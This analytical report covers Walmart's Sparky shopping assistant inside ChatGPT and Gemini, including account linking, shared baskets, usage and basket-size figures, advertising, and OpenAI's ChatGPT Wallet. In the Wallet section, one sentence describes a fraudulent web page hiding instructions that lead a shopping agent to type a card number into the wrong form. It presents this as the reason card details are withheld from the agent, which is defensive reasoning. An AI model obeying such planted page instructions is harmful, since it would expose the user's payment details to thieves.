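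ChatGPT fills in the tool's inputs, perhaps with "board game, age nine, under $30", rather than forwarding the whole conversation to Walmart. An app may ask for a brief statement of what the user wants if that helps with the task, but not for the full chat history. ChatGPT can remember facts about a user from earlier conversations, but it doesn't use these memories with apps unless the user allows it.

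OpenAI recommends that apps use one tool to fetch data and another to display it. For example, if a shopper has told ChatGPT that only three people will be playing, Walmart's search tool could return 30 board games and ChatGPT could drop those that need four players before the second tool displays the rest. This lets ChatGPT use details that Walmart never receives, but it also lets OpenAI's model influence which Walmart products the shopper sees. Walmart could avoid that by searching and displaying the results with a single tool.

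The screens run in a sealed-off window in the chat, and the window can expand to fill the display. Walmart couldn't easily put its existing website in that window. OpenAI discourages apps from embedding outside web pages, applies stricter review to those that do, and often refuses to distribute them widely.

### Linking a Walmart account

Until the parent signs in, Walmart doesn't know whose basket to use. ChatGPT apps link accounts through OAuth, a widely used system for giving one service limited access to an account on another. OpenAI's *Authentication* guide describes the process, which for Walmart would go roughly like this:

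1. ChatGPT finds out from Walmart's server where customers sign in, and identifies itself to Walmart's sign-in system.
2. When the parent first uses a tool that needs an account, ChatGPT sends them to Walmart's sign-in page.
3. The parent signs in and agrees to the permissions on the page.
4. Walmart's system gives ChatGPT a code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token.
5. ChatGPT attaches the token to its later requests, and Walmart's server checks each time that the token is valid and covers the request.

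The parent types the password on Walmart's page, so ChatGPT doesn't need to see it. OpenAI also bans apps from collecting passwords themselves.

An access token lets ChatGPT return to the customer's account until the token expires, whereas the payment token in Instant Checkout worked for a single purchase. Depending on the permissions Walmart chose, the access token may cover data such as past orders as well as the basket. It doesn't contain a card number, but a thief who stole it could learn more about the customer than from a used payment token. Walmart can reduce the risk by keeping the permissions narrow and the expiry times short. It can also check OpenAI's digital certificate to confirm that a request comes from ChatGPT.

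OpenAI lets a retailer offer the same tool with or without a linked account, so Walmart could let the parent look at board games anonymously and ask them to sign in only when they add one to the basket. That would suit the many ChatGPT shoppers who are still doing research.

### Three items in one basket

With basket synchronisation, a customer sees the same basket in Walmart's app, on its website and in ChatGPT. The simplest way to do this is for Walmart to keep one copy on its own servers, linked to the customer's account. The app, the website and ChatGPT then all read and change that copy.

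Suppose the parent has already started a basket in the Walmart app. The prices here are made up.

| Day | Where the parent shops | Item added | Basket total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Walmart app | Peanut butter, $4 | $4 |
| Tuesday | Walmart app | Kitchen foil, $6 | $10 |
| Wednesday | Sparky in ChatGPT | Board game, $28 | $38 |

On Wednesday the parent pays once for all three. The basket is over $35, so Walmart ships it free under the website's usual terms, and the total is $38 before tax. Under Instant Checkout, the board game would have been a separate order. If the same shipping terms applied in the chat, the parent would have paid $6.99 to ship the game and another $6.99 to ship the peanut butter and foil, for a total of $51.98.

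One order can also mean one delivery, which was Danker's answer to the complaint about five boxes. But the board game may still arrive in its own box, even from a shared basket, if it comes from a different warehouse or a third-party seller.

As under Instant Checkout, a repeated message could leave the parent with two board games. OpenAI tells developers to design tools so that a repeated call has no further effect, for example by setting the number of games to one instead of adding one. Developers must also label any tool that changes something outside ChatGPT, so that ChatGPT can ask the shopper to confirm first.

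### Paying in Walmart's system

Under OpenAI's app rules, retailers are to send shoppers to their own websites to pay, and apps may not collect card details or embed another company's checkout. ChatGPT can give the retailer's payment page a link back to the conversation. The parent could tap through to Walmart, pay with the card saved there, and return to ChatGPT to ask about wrapping paper.

Alternatively, customers may pay in the chat with a card saved at Walmart, the other method OpenAI allows. In announcing the Walmart app, OpenAI mentioned only support for "Walmart payments", which fits either method. With both, a returning customer avoids the retyping that Instant Checkout required.

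OpenAI's rules for apps exclude some of Walmart's business. Apps can sell only physical goods, not subscriptions. Walmart can recognise a Walmart+ member in ChatGPT and ship a small order free, but it can't sell a membership there to a shopper facing a $6.99 shipping charge. The rules also ban advertisements in apps, so Walmart can't simply bring over the paid placements that retailers show on their own sites.

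### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI's documents show fairly clearly who gets most of the information about a sale. The table assumes that the parent pays on Walmart's website.

| Information | OpenAI | Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation before Sparky opens | All of it | Only what ChatGPT puts in the tool's inputs |
| Walmart password and saved card | No | Yes |
| Board games that Walmart's tool suggests | Yes | Yes |
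| Peanut butter and foil already in the basket | Only if Walmart's app sends them | Yes |
| Past purchases | Only if Walmart's app sends them | Yes |
| Completed order | Only if Walmart's app or the shopper reports it | Yes |

Walmart can mark part of a tool's reply for the screen only. ChatGPT's model never receives that part, so Walmart could show the parent the whole basket without sending the peanut butter and foil to the model. But the reply still passes through ChatGPT on its way to the screen, so OpenAI's systems may handle data that its model doesn't receive. For more privacy, the screen can connect directly to Walmart's computers, as long as Walmart declares their addresses in advance.

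Walmart still learns little about what led the shopper to the product. OpenAI bans apps from obtaining or reconstructing the full chat and from collecting protected health information. For example, supplements sold well during the pilot, but Walmart probably couldn't have Sparky ask in ChatGPT whether a customer takes a GLP-1 drug, even if the customer had been discussing one with ChatGPT a minute earlier. ChatGPT could pass on a request for "high-protein powder, easy to digest" without giving the reason.

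With Sparky, however, Walmart can add a regular customer's order to the same account as their years of earlier purchases, which the published messages for Instant Checkout didn't allow. Sparky can use that history to suggest other products, and Walmart can see whether customers who first came through ChatGPT return.

### The January deal with Google

Walmart planned linked accounts and a shared basket for Gemini while Instant Checkout was still running. On 11 January 2026, Walmart and Google announced a shopping service for Gemini that Walmart would build using UCP (Walmart, 2026). Gemini would include products from Walmart and Sam's Club in its answers when relevant, such as when someone asked what to take on a spring camping trip. Customers who linked their accounts would get suggestions based on what they had bought online and in stores. Walmart would combine their order with anything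 already in their basket and apply their membership benefits.

*Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini* (Kang, 2026) reported that the service would start in "the coming months" with clothing, household goods, entertainment and food. At first, it would exclude fresh and frozen food and items from third-party sellers. Gemini might also show Walmart products to people who weren't shopping, if their questions suggested they were likely to buy. Walmart promised delivery of hundreds of thousands of local products in as little as 30 minutes. It planned to start in the United States and later expand to other countries.

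UCP does much the same job as ACP, the standard behind Instant Checkout. Google developed UCP with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, according to *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026). A shop publishes a file at a standard address on its website. The file lists what the shop's computers can do, such as take an order or apply a discount, and which payment services they accept. An AI assistant reads the file to determine which messages it can send.

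Handa and Gupta, who run commerce engineering at Google, demonstrate this with a made-up flower shop. The assistant reads the shop's file and asks for a bouquet of red roses. The shop opens a checkout session and returns a price of $35. When the assistant sends the discount code "10OFF", the shop takes off $3.50 and returns a total of $31.50. As in ACP, the shop calculates the total and remains the merchant of record.

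The file lets developers connect an assistant to many shops without writing separate software for each one. To offer checkout in Gemini, Google also requires a shop to have a Merchant Center account, supply suitable products and fill in a form to express interest. UCP messages can also travel over MCP, the standard that ChatGPT apps use, so Walmart may have been able to reuse some of its work.

### Where a Gemini shopper would pay

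Reports of the January deal disagree about how customers would pay. Kang wrote that they would buy "directly on Gemini", and Particle's *Google Launches Open UCP With Walmart To Enable Native AI Checkout* said they would pay in the chat with Google Pay. According to Customer Experience Dive (2026), they would complete the purchase in Walmart's own checkout. This last version seems closer to Walmart's announcement, in which the company promised to take people from inspiration to purchase in "familiar" Walmart surroundings.

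UCP allows both. In the standard form, called native checkout, the shopper pays on Google's own pages with a card saved in Google Wallet, according to a Google help page for merchants. This would feel a lot like Instant Checkout to the shopper. In the embedded option, the retailer's checkout appears in a frame inside Gemini. According to Google's developer guide, this option is only for approved merchants, such as those with complicated checkouts. An embedded checkout could explain the conflicting reports, because the customer would stay in Gemini but pay on a Walmart page. Walmart didn't name either option in its announcement.

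Google's own tools did not yet fully support the shared basket Walmart had announced. UCP's first release already included account linking, according to PPC Land's *Universal Commerce Protocol could make checkout buttons obsolete*, but Google's developer guide listed account linking and multi-item baskets as upcoming features of its service. Google's March additions to UCP covered both, but only as optional features, according to The Paypers' *Google expands Universal Commerce Protocol with new agentic shopping tools*. Walmart therefore had to wait for these features or build its own.

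### What Sparky was meant to add to Gemini

By March, Walmart was planning to put Sparky itself in Gemini. Customers would sign in to Walmart, keep the same basket and pay in Walmart's system, just as in ChatGPT, according to The Paypers (2026). This would rule out checkout on Google's own pages, a possibility the January reports had left open.

It would also change which assistant answers the shopper. Suppose Gemini recommends a tent from Walmart and the shopper asks whether it will stand up to strong wind. With UCP alone, Gemini can answer from whatever product information it has. With Sparky, Walmart's assistant can answer and then suggest stronger pegs. This division of work fits Danker's idea of agentic commerce, which he described at the Morgan Stanley conference as two AI agents that "might be working together to complete a task", according to Digital Commerce 360. Here, Gemini would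 contribute the context of the trip, and Sparky would contribute information about the shop and the customer's past orders.

The difference for customers might be fairly small. The January plan already included personal suggestions, a combined basket and membership benefits, and Particle reports that by then Danker was talking about Gemini's agent working with Walmart's. Walmart had more to gain, because it could improve one assistant and use it everywhere, and it would have more control over which products a customer saw after the first one. Danker told Axios that customers would get "the same personalized Walmart experience" wherever they started.

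Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* introduced the company's own shopping cart, Universal Cart, which holds products from several retailers and works across Google's services. Shoppers can pay with Google Pay or move the items to the retailer's site. Google named Walmart among the retailers that would support these checkout features "soon". PPC Land's *Google's Universal Cart wants to follow you everywhere you shop* (2026) reported in May that the cart would reach Search and Gemini in the United States that summer.

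Universal Cart could again split a shopper's order between two carts, the problem Sparky was supposed to solve. If the parent puts the board game in Google's cart and pays with Google Pay, the peanut butter and foil may stay in Walmart's basket. Moving the game to Walmart's site could keep the three items together, but only if Walmart adds it to the existing basket instead of starting a new one.

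### What launched and when

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that Walmart's ChatGPT app was available in web browsers and that iPhone and Android versions would follow "shortly". Retail Dive confirmed that the app used Sparky.

Who could use the app at first is less certain. The Paypers reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers got it in March and that free users would follow later in the spring. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention this limit. It says free users would get ChatGPT's new shopping features that week, but those were OpenAI's own tools for finding and comparing products, separate from Walmart's app. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and a staged launch is plausible.

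| Version | Timing given in March 2026 | Launch confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a web browser | Available from 24 March | Yes |
| ChatGPT on iPhone and Android | Shortly afterwards | No, a plan |
| Free ChatGPT users | Later in the spring | No, a plan |
| Gemini | April | No, a plan |
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | None | No, only talks |

The April date for Gemini is the least certain. When Google announced Universal Cart, it still described Walmart's checkout features as coming soon. Those features are separate from Sparky, so their timing doesn't prove that Sparky was late, but a key part of Walmart's shopping service in Gemini was still unfinished more than four months after the January announcement.

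The plan for Claude was much less advanced. The Paypers reported only that Walmart was discussing a possible version of Sparky with Anthropic, and gave no date.

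## April to November 2026: Sparky's use, basket sizes and advertising

Walmart has published no figures for Sparky inside ChatGPT or Gemini, so nobody outside the companies knows how many people have used it there, how many bought something or what they spent. Its executives gave investors figures for Sparky throughout 2026, but didn't separate Walmart's own app and website from other companies' chatbots.

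In February, David Guggina, by then head of Walmart's US business, said Sparky users spent about 35% more per order than other shoppers, PPC Land reports. Sparky hadn't yet reached ChatGPT, so the figure can only describe Walmart's own app and website. By March, half of Walmart's app users had tried the assistant. In August 2025, two months after the launch, McMillon had told investors that AI hadn't yet affected sales, though he expected Sparky to become "the primary vehicle" for shopping at Walmart, according to Customer Experience Dive.

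In May 2026, Furner said that Sparky's weekly active users had more than doubled in one quarter, according to the market data site Barchart. EarningsBeat, which summarises earnings calls, quotes Walmart's management as saying that units bought through Sparky had "grown more than 4x the previous quarter". In June, PYMNTS's *The Era of Guessing What’s on the Shelf Is Over* (2026) reported that Sparky users consistently had larger baskets than other customers, but gave no percentage.

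In August, Furner said that 70% more customers were using Sparky than a year earlier, and that they spent 40% more per order than people who didn't use it, according to a transcript on the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog, *沃爾瑪 (WMT) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. On 19 November he told analysts that US use had more than doubled from a year earlier and that baskets were 40% larger, according to a Chinese-language report, 格隆汇's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026).

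| Date | Quarter covered | Use of Sparky | Spending by Sparky users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Not stated | No growth figure | About 35% more per order |
| May 2026 | February to April | Weekly users more than doubled within the quarter | Larger baskets, no figure |
| August 2026 | May to July | 70% more customers than a year earlier | 40% more per order |
| November 2026 | August to October | US use more than doubled on the year | Baskets 40% larger |

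The growth figures are hard to reconcile. If weekly users doubled between February and April and didn't fall afterwards, a rise of only 70% over the year to the summer would mean that fewer people used Sparky in January 2026 than just after its launch. That is possible, since a new button attracts people who tap it once out of curiosity.

A more likely explanation is that Walmart counted different things. If a million people each used Sparky in one week of a 13-week quarter, it would average about 77,000 weekly users. If they each used it in two weeks, the weekly average would double but the number of customers would stay the same. The November figure may be different again, because "use" could mean conversations instead of people. Walmart gave no absolute number with any of these percentages, so the fourfold rise in units could have started from a very low base.

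Walmart's ChatGPT app was available for only about the last five weeks of the February-to-April quarter, and at first only in web browsers, so most of that quarter's growth probably came from Walmart's own app. The later figures could include more users from ChatGPT, but Walmart hasn't said whether it counts them.

### Larger baskets and the people who fill them

Best (2026) wrote in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* that using Sparky "has led to a 40% increase in basket size". Furner's claim in August was weaker because he compared customers who use Sparky with customers who don't, and the two groups may already have had different shopping to do.

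They probably did. People usually search Walmart's app for staples such as milk and bananas, while they ask Sparky for more complicated things, often from several departments, according to PPC Land. In August, Furner gave the example of a customer who asked Sparky for a high-protein meal plan for the week. A week's groceries would be a large order even without Sparky.

This selection effect could produce the whole gap. Suppose a weekly shop always costs $100 and a top-up always costs $25, whether or not the customer uses Sparky, and that customers use Sparky mostly for weekly shops.

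| Orders | Weekly shops at $100 | Top-ups at $25 | Total spending | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Sparky | 60 | 40 | $7,000 | $70 |
| Without Sparky | 100 | 200 | $15,000 | $50 |

The average order with Sparky is 40% larger, even though Sparky hasn't made any order larger. If the mix of orders differed less, Sparky could explain part of the gap. For example, if only 45 of the 100 Sparky orders were weekly shops, the mix alone would give an average of $58.75, and Sparky would have to enlarge each order by about 19% to bring the average to $70.

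The gap in basket size didn't shrink as the number of users grew, which is weak evidence that Sparky itself increases spending. If the gap existed only because Walmart's biggest spenders used Sparky first, it should have shrunk as more ordinary customers joined. But the gap may depend more on the kind of order than the kind of person. For example, families who plan a week's meals with Sparky need about the same amount of food whether they started using it early or late.

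The two groups may also differ in income. Upper-income households led Walmart's latest gains in market share, according to *Walmart's shopper base is shifting* (Borrelli, 2026). If these households are also more likely to use Sparky, their larger budgets explain part of the 40%, but Walmart hasn't published users' incomes.

The effect of membership is harder to judge. In August Walmart's finance chief, John David Rainey, said that members spend about four times as much as non-members, and presented this as a sign of extra sales. Much of the difference may be selection, because free delivery is worth most to people who already plan to order often. If members are also more likely to use Sparky, they could raise or lower its basket figure. Members tend to buy more, but they can get small orders delivered free, so they have less reason to combine purchases into one big order.

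In Walmart's *Q1 FY '27 Buyside Investor Call* (2026), Rainey made a similar comparison, saying that customers who shop both online and in stores spend three times as much as those who shop only in stores. A large family with a lot to buy is likely to shop both ways, so the comparison can't show how much more a store customer would spend after starting to order online.

### What basket size leaves out

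Even if Sparky enlarges orders, Walmart may not sell more. Suppose a family places two $70 orders a week, then starts planning its meals with Sparky and places one $140 order instead. Its average basket has doubled but its spending hasn't changed. Walmart would still save money, because one delivery costs less than two.

Basket size also counts only people who buy, whereas the disappointing figure from Instant Checkout was a conversion rate. If 10 out of 100 shoppers buy and spend $50 each, Walmart sells $500 of goods. If only six buy but spend $70 each, the basket is 40% larger but sales fall to $420. A basket figure for Sparky in ChatGPT would not show whether it had solved the pilot's conversion problem unless Walmart also published how many people opened Sparky and how many of them bought.

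### A test Walmart could run alone

Walmart controls its own app, so it could measure Sparky's effect there without help from OpenAI or Google. It could hide the "Ask Sparky" button from a random group of customers for a few months, then compare their average order with that of everyone who had the button, including those who never tapped it. Leaving those people out would bring back the selection effect.

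In the example above, customers with the button place 400 orders worth $22,000, an average of $55. If Sparky adds nothing, customers without the button should also average $55. If Sparky causes the entire gap, the 100 orders placed with it would have averaged $50 without it, so customers without the button should average $50. The test could therefore distinguish the two explanations, even though both predict the same 40% gap between Sparky users and non-users.

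Walmart should also compare total spending per customer over several months, to detect families who just combine two orders into one. Comparing each customer's orders before and after they first used Sparky would be simpler, but someone may well first open it in the week of a birthday party, when the order would have been large anyway.

Walmart may have run such a test privately, since a company of its size can easily hide a button from some customers, but it hasn't published one.

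### Photographed lists, shelf lights and voice

On 30 October Walmart announced six additions to Sparky for the holidays. The most useful is probably one that turns a shopping list into a basket. Customers can photograph a handwritten list or export one from their phone's Notes app.

*Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Walmart's demonstration, in which Sparky builds a nine-item list costing $64.21. Sparky first looks for products the customer has bought before, and recommends products for items the customer has never bought. It also reports that the customer's usual Glad bin bags are out of stock and names the store it checked.

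This function could widen the gap in basket sizes without changing what anyone buys, because people who photograph a shopping list usually need many things. If the figure for the holiday quarter rises above 40%, the reason may be shoppers who have started photographing their lists.

Customers can also show Sparky a problem in a photo. In Walmart's example, a customer uploads a photo of a sweater with a hot chocolate stain. Sparky suggests a colour-safe spray and a gentle detergent, and warns the customer to test the spray on a hidden spot because the red and green yarn might run. It then shows stain removers to buy. The same function can find clothes similar to those in a photo.

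In a store, a customer can ask Sparky to make a product's shelf label flash. Walmart added this tool to its app in October, according to Silberstein. Sparky can also write a recipe and put the ingredients in the basket, or suggest healthier ones. Furner said in August that Sparky checked what a customer had recently bought online and in stores so that they wouldn't buy the same ingredients twice.

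The October additions were available to US customers by 5 November. Customers could also use Sparky in Spanish or French, which Walmart needed for Mexico and Canada. By 19 November, Walmart had launched Sparky in both countries and at Sam's Club in the United States, according to 格隆汇. It had not yet added voice, which it expected to have throughout the chain by the end of the year.

The demonstrations show what Sparky is supposed to do, but Walmart published no figures on how often Sparky misreads handwriting or picks the wrong product. Those errors matter more when Sparky fills a whole basket from one photograph, although the customer can still check the basket before paying.

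Walmart is also gathering more information from its shops to improve Sparky. PYMNTS reported in June that Vasudev had told The Information the company was recording how people used its app in stores, tracking their conversations with staff, and drawing on services such as urgent care and car repair. The aim was to connect what shoppers want with what is on the shelf. ChatGPT and Gemini can't collect most of this information themselves, so it could help Sparky give better answers about a particular store. A customer's question to a shop assistant may also influence what a chatbot suggests later, which not every customer will expect.

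### Why Walmart wants the conversation as well as the sale

Advertising brings in little of Walmart's revenue but a good deal of its profit. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Walmart earned $6.4 billion from advertising worldwide, 46% more than the year before, according to PPC Land. The sales forecast in ABC News' *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (2026) implies total sales of about $713 billion that year, so advertising equalled roughly 0.9% of sales. Yet advertising and membership fees together provide around a third of operating income, Barchart reports. Walmart sells groceries in huge quantities at thin margins, while adverts cost very little to show.

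Sales at Walmart Connect, the company's US advertising arm, rose 33% in the quarter to October 2025, excluding the television maker Vizio, according to EMARKETER. Growth was 41% in the next quarter and 43% in the quarter to July 2026. Walmart's worldwide advertising sales rose 37% in the first quarter of the current fiscal year and 38% in the second. Rainey told investors in May that Walmart could "easily" double its advertising sales as a share of the value of the goods it sells, which would match the best in the industry.

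None of these figures shows how much advertisers spend in Sparky. Walmart first tested adverts there in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Walmart did not mention advertising in its announcement a year later, and Rijo notes that it hasn't said whether companies pay for any of the products listed under "Sparky's Picks".

When a customer's handwritten list includes "paper plates" without a brand, Sparky chooses one. Suppose 500,000 such customers each buy a $5 pack. Sparky's choice then determines which company gets $2.5 million in sales. If a company would pay 10% of that to be chosen, Walmart could earn $250,000 on top of its usual profit on the plates.

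Walmart hasn't published the rules for choosing a brand, but its demonstrations give some idea of what helps:

- The customer has bought the product before.
- The customer's usual store has it in stock.
- The product's description fits the request. The first stain remover in Walmart's example carries the label "Color-safe formula, gentle on patterned knits".

This would favour brands that customers already buy. A newcomer's best chance may come when the usual product runs out, as the Glad bags did, or when a customer adds something new to the list. Good product descriptions should also help, though Sparky may have written the stain remover's label to suit the question.

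Sparky could also cost Walmart some advertising income. PPC Land argues that larger baskets create more space for sponsored products, but a customer whose list becomes a basket in one step sees few of the search pages where Walmart sells that space. Masters saw the same problem in chatbots that send people straight to a product. Walmart can make up for the lost income by selling places in Sparky's answers, but then it has to decide how clearly to label them. A customer who finds out that a brand paid to be the "pick" may trust the next pick less, and a customer who uploads a photographed list leaves most of the choices to Sparky.

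Sparky is less useful for advertising in ChatGPT because OpenAI bans adverts inside apps. Walmart makes its normal profit on goods ordered there, but brands can't pay it to appear in the conversation. OpenAI began testing its own adverts in February 2026 and asked brands to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. Target was among the first to take part. If a shopper discusses presents with ChatGPT before opening Sparky, any money from adverts in that part of the conversation goes to OpenAI. To earn advertising income from a ChatGPT shopper, Walmart has to bring that person back to its own app or website later.

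### New customers from ChatGPT

In March, Danker claimed that ChatGPT brought Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. That claim is therefore important to the case for being in ChatGPT, but it predates Sparky's opening there, so it describes people who found Walmart through ChatGPT's own answers and isn't evidence that Sparky attracts customers.

PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT was "outpacing search engines" at finding new customers. This is probably true only of the share of buyers who are new, not the number. If ChatGPT sent Walmart 10,000 buyers, 20% of them new, and search engines sent 200,000, 10% of them new, ChatGPT would have twice the share but bring in 2,000 new customers, against 20,000 from search. The real numbers aren't public, but ChatGPT supplied under 1% of visits to Walmart's site in August 2025, so it would be surprising if it brought in more new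 customers than Google.

The comparison with search may also overstate ChatGPT's advantage in attracting new customers. Many people type "Walmart" into a search engine to reach the website, and most of them have presumably shopped there before. Including them lowers the share of new customers from search, even if search is good at introducing Walmart to people who haven't shopped there. A fairer comparison would use only people who searched for a product, such as "protein powder", without naming a shop.

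Danker's explanation, that heavy ChatGPT users aren't typical Walmart customers, is plausible, but it suggests the advantage could fade. As more typical Walmart customers start using ChatGPT, a smaller share of the buyers it sends will be new. Walmart's prices, range and reach may be a more lasting advantage. According to PPC Land, they are why Walmart's products appear in many of ChatGPT's answers, even for people who aren't shopping.

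Some of the customers counted as new may have shopped at Walmart before. Instant Checkout's published messages didn't identify a Walmart account, so a regular customer who used a different email address in ChatGPT could have looked new unless Walmart matched their other details. Linked accounts in Sparky should let Walmart count new customers in ChatGPT more reliably than it could during the pilot.

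A new customer's value depends mostly on what they do after the first order. Someone who buys one tub of protein powder and never returns brings in a few dollars of profit, but a customer who installs the app may join Walmart+, order every week and see adverts for years. Walmart can track these customers through their accounts, but it hasn't said how many came back.

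## November 2026: OpenAI returns to payments with ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, about eight months after it began withdrawing Instant Checkout, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets AI agents pay without access to the user's card details. OpenAI's agent now goes to the merchant, whereas Instant Checkout required merchants to bring their checkouts into the chat.

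OpenAI had made the idea public in June, when it announced a partnership with Visa. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see, although it might feel similar to Apple Pay. The companies were considering coding agents as well as shoppers. OpenAI's Codex, for example, might one day buy its own computing services within limits set by its user.

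### A purchase with the Wallet

At launch, the Wallet works only through "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents. Users must be ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, aged 18 or over, with an eligible US-issued card.

Suppose a subscriber who has added a card to the Wallet asks a dot to buy a tub of protein powder and a shaker bottle. The dot finds both at an online shop and prepares a $65 order, including tax. The subscriber sees the items, the total and the card, and must pass a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan to approve the order. The approval creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

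The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, expiry date and security code. The shop charges the token, and the $65 appears on the subscriber's real card. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that each token is specific to one purchase.

A shop's payment page can presumably accept these details as it would any other card's, which would explain why OpenAI says businesses can accept the Wallet with their existing systems. Instant Checkout also hid the card number from most merchants, but it required them to build a connection that could receive a token.

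Hiding the card from the agent makes sense because a dot reads web pages written by strangers. A fraudulent page might contain hidden instructions to type a card number into the wrong form. The agent can't reveal a number it never had, and a stolen token is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card.

The subscriber keeps the card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes, such as when the shaker bottle arrives broken. The outcome is less clear if the dot picks the wrong product and the subscriber approves it without noticing. Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express would cover erroneous purchases made by registered AI agents. If dots count as registered agents, American Express customers may have some protection against such mistakes.

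### How it differs from Instant Checkout

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Where the order is placed | In the chat | On the merchant's website |
| Who has to connect | Each merchant, to ChatGPT | OpenAI, to three card networks |
| Several items in one order | No | Apparently yes |
| Merchant of record | The merchant | The merchant, as far as OpenAI's description shows |
| Evidence that the shopper agreed | No field for it in the published messages | A record of each approval |
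| OpenAI's charge | A fee on each sale, 4% for Shopify merchants | No share of sales at first |
| Who could use it at launch | US users on Free, Plus and Pro plans | US Pro subscribers aged 18 and over |

The second row probably matters most. *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*, a guide from the payments company Checkout.com, explains that a merchant that takes payment in the chat has to build tools for handling each change to an order. Few merchants finished this kind of work for Instant Checkout. For the Wallet, OpenAI deals with three card networks that most American online shops already accept.

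Because the order goes through the merchant's own checkout, a dot should be able to buy whatever a person could put in the same basket. OpenAI's description of the approval screen also refers to "items" in the plural, and OpenAI has announced no one-item limit.

OpenAI says users buy directly from businesses, which stay in control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. This is the role of a merchant of record, though OpenAI doesn't use the term. Sales tax should be simpler than under Instant Checkout, because each business calculates it as for any other order on its website. A state tax office would also have less reason to treat OpenAI as a marketplace, since OpenAI doesn't run the checkout or take a commission.

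OpenAI takes no commission for now. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's product work on payments, as saying the company first wants to build "a really great foundation" with merchants and card networks. OpenAI could introduce a fee later, but merchants who object may find it easier to block agents than to remove a checkout they have spent months building.

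The number of possible buyers is small for now. Inquisitr reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September. At most about 8% of users therefore pay, and Pro is only one of the paid plans. Luke Gebb, head of innovation at American Express, said the companies deliberately limited the launch so they could watch it in "a contained environment". In April he told Fortune that agentic commerce had probably produced as many press releases as transactions.

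### What merchants have to do

Merchants don't need to build a new checkout for the Wallet, but they may have to change systems that block automated visitors. OpenAI warns that some websites could block its agents by accident. Constantin reports that OpenAI's Commerce Partner Playbook, a guide for businesses published with the Wallet, covers letting ChatGPT's agents through firewalls and uploading product feeds.

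Once the agent is on the site, the shop may still decline the $65 order or cancel it later, even if the subscriber has approved it with a fingerprint. Fraud systems check for signs that a buyer isn't who they seem to be, and a dot can produce several at once. It may fill in a form faster than a person could, for example, or connect from a data centre.

Refusing every agent to avoid fraud would be expensive. Suppose a shop earns $5 on each legitimate $50 order and loses $45, the cost of the goods, on each fraudulent one. If 100 of 1,000 agent orders were fraudulent, the shop would break even, because it would earn $4,500 on the other 900 and lose $4,500 to fraud. If only 10 were fraudulent, it would make a profit of $4,500 by accepting them all. It would make more if it could distinguish agents making approved purchases from thieves' programs.

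OpenAI is working on this with the fraud prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment companies Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa had also been changing its tokens, and the data it collects with them, to suit purchases by agents. Nayak expects the necessary infrastructure to take time.

Declined orders will also make any future conversion figure harder to interpret. If 30 subscribers each approve a purchase and the shop's fraud system rejects six of the orders, the Wallet loses a fifth of the sales that shoppers approved. A retailer would have to count approvals separately from completed orders to tell whether it lost sales because shoppers chose not to buy or because the fraud system rejected their orders.

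Some businesses refuse agents on purpose, and the Playbook can't help with those. Amazon is the largest, and United Airlines announced a ban two days before the Wallet's launch. United's policy also covers agents that reach its systems through travel agencies (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

### Whether a dot can shop at Walmart

Neither Walmart nor OpenAI has publicly said whether Walmart accepts purchases made with the Wallet. Walmart's plans suggest it wants agents to buy from it, but under conditions it sets.

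On 21 October, three weeks before the Wallet opened, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced the Walmart Agent Gateway, which lets outside AI agents shop at Walmart. It also introduced Agent Profiles, which let customers control those agents, and new terms for their use. According to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, agents can use the tools to find products and complete transactions.

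EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that Walmart built the Gateway because its ordinary website is slow for agents and they make mistakes there. The Gateway was to start as a beta for companies and developers, covering both Walmart and Sam's Club. It conflicts somewhat with OpenAI's approach, since the Wallet relies on merchants letting agents use their existing websites. A dot may therefore need a connection to the Gateway before it can shop at Walmart reliably, and the Gateway would also have to accept the Wallet's token.

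Walmart planned to launch Agent Profiles in November. Customers would be able to track an agent's orders, set a spending limit and withdraw its access, according to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026). They could also choose to approve every purchase, but with the Wallet they might have to approve each one twice, once for Walmart and once for OpenAI. If they let the agent buy up to $100 without approval at Walmart, the Wallet would still require a fingerprint for each purchase.

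The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart will keep agents' purchases separate from personal orders. This protects privacy if it means that an agent can't look through the customer's order history. If it also means a separate basket, shoppers could again pay extra shipping on small orders, which was the pilot's most costly fault for them.

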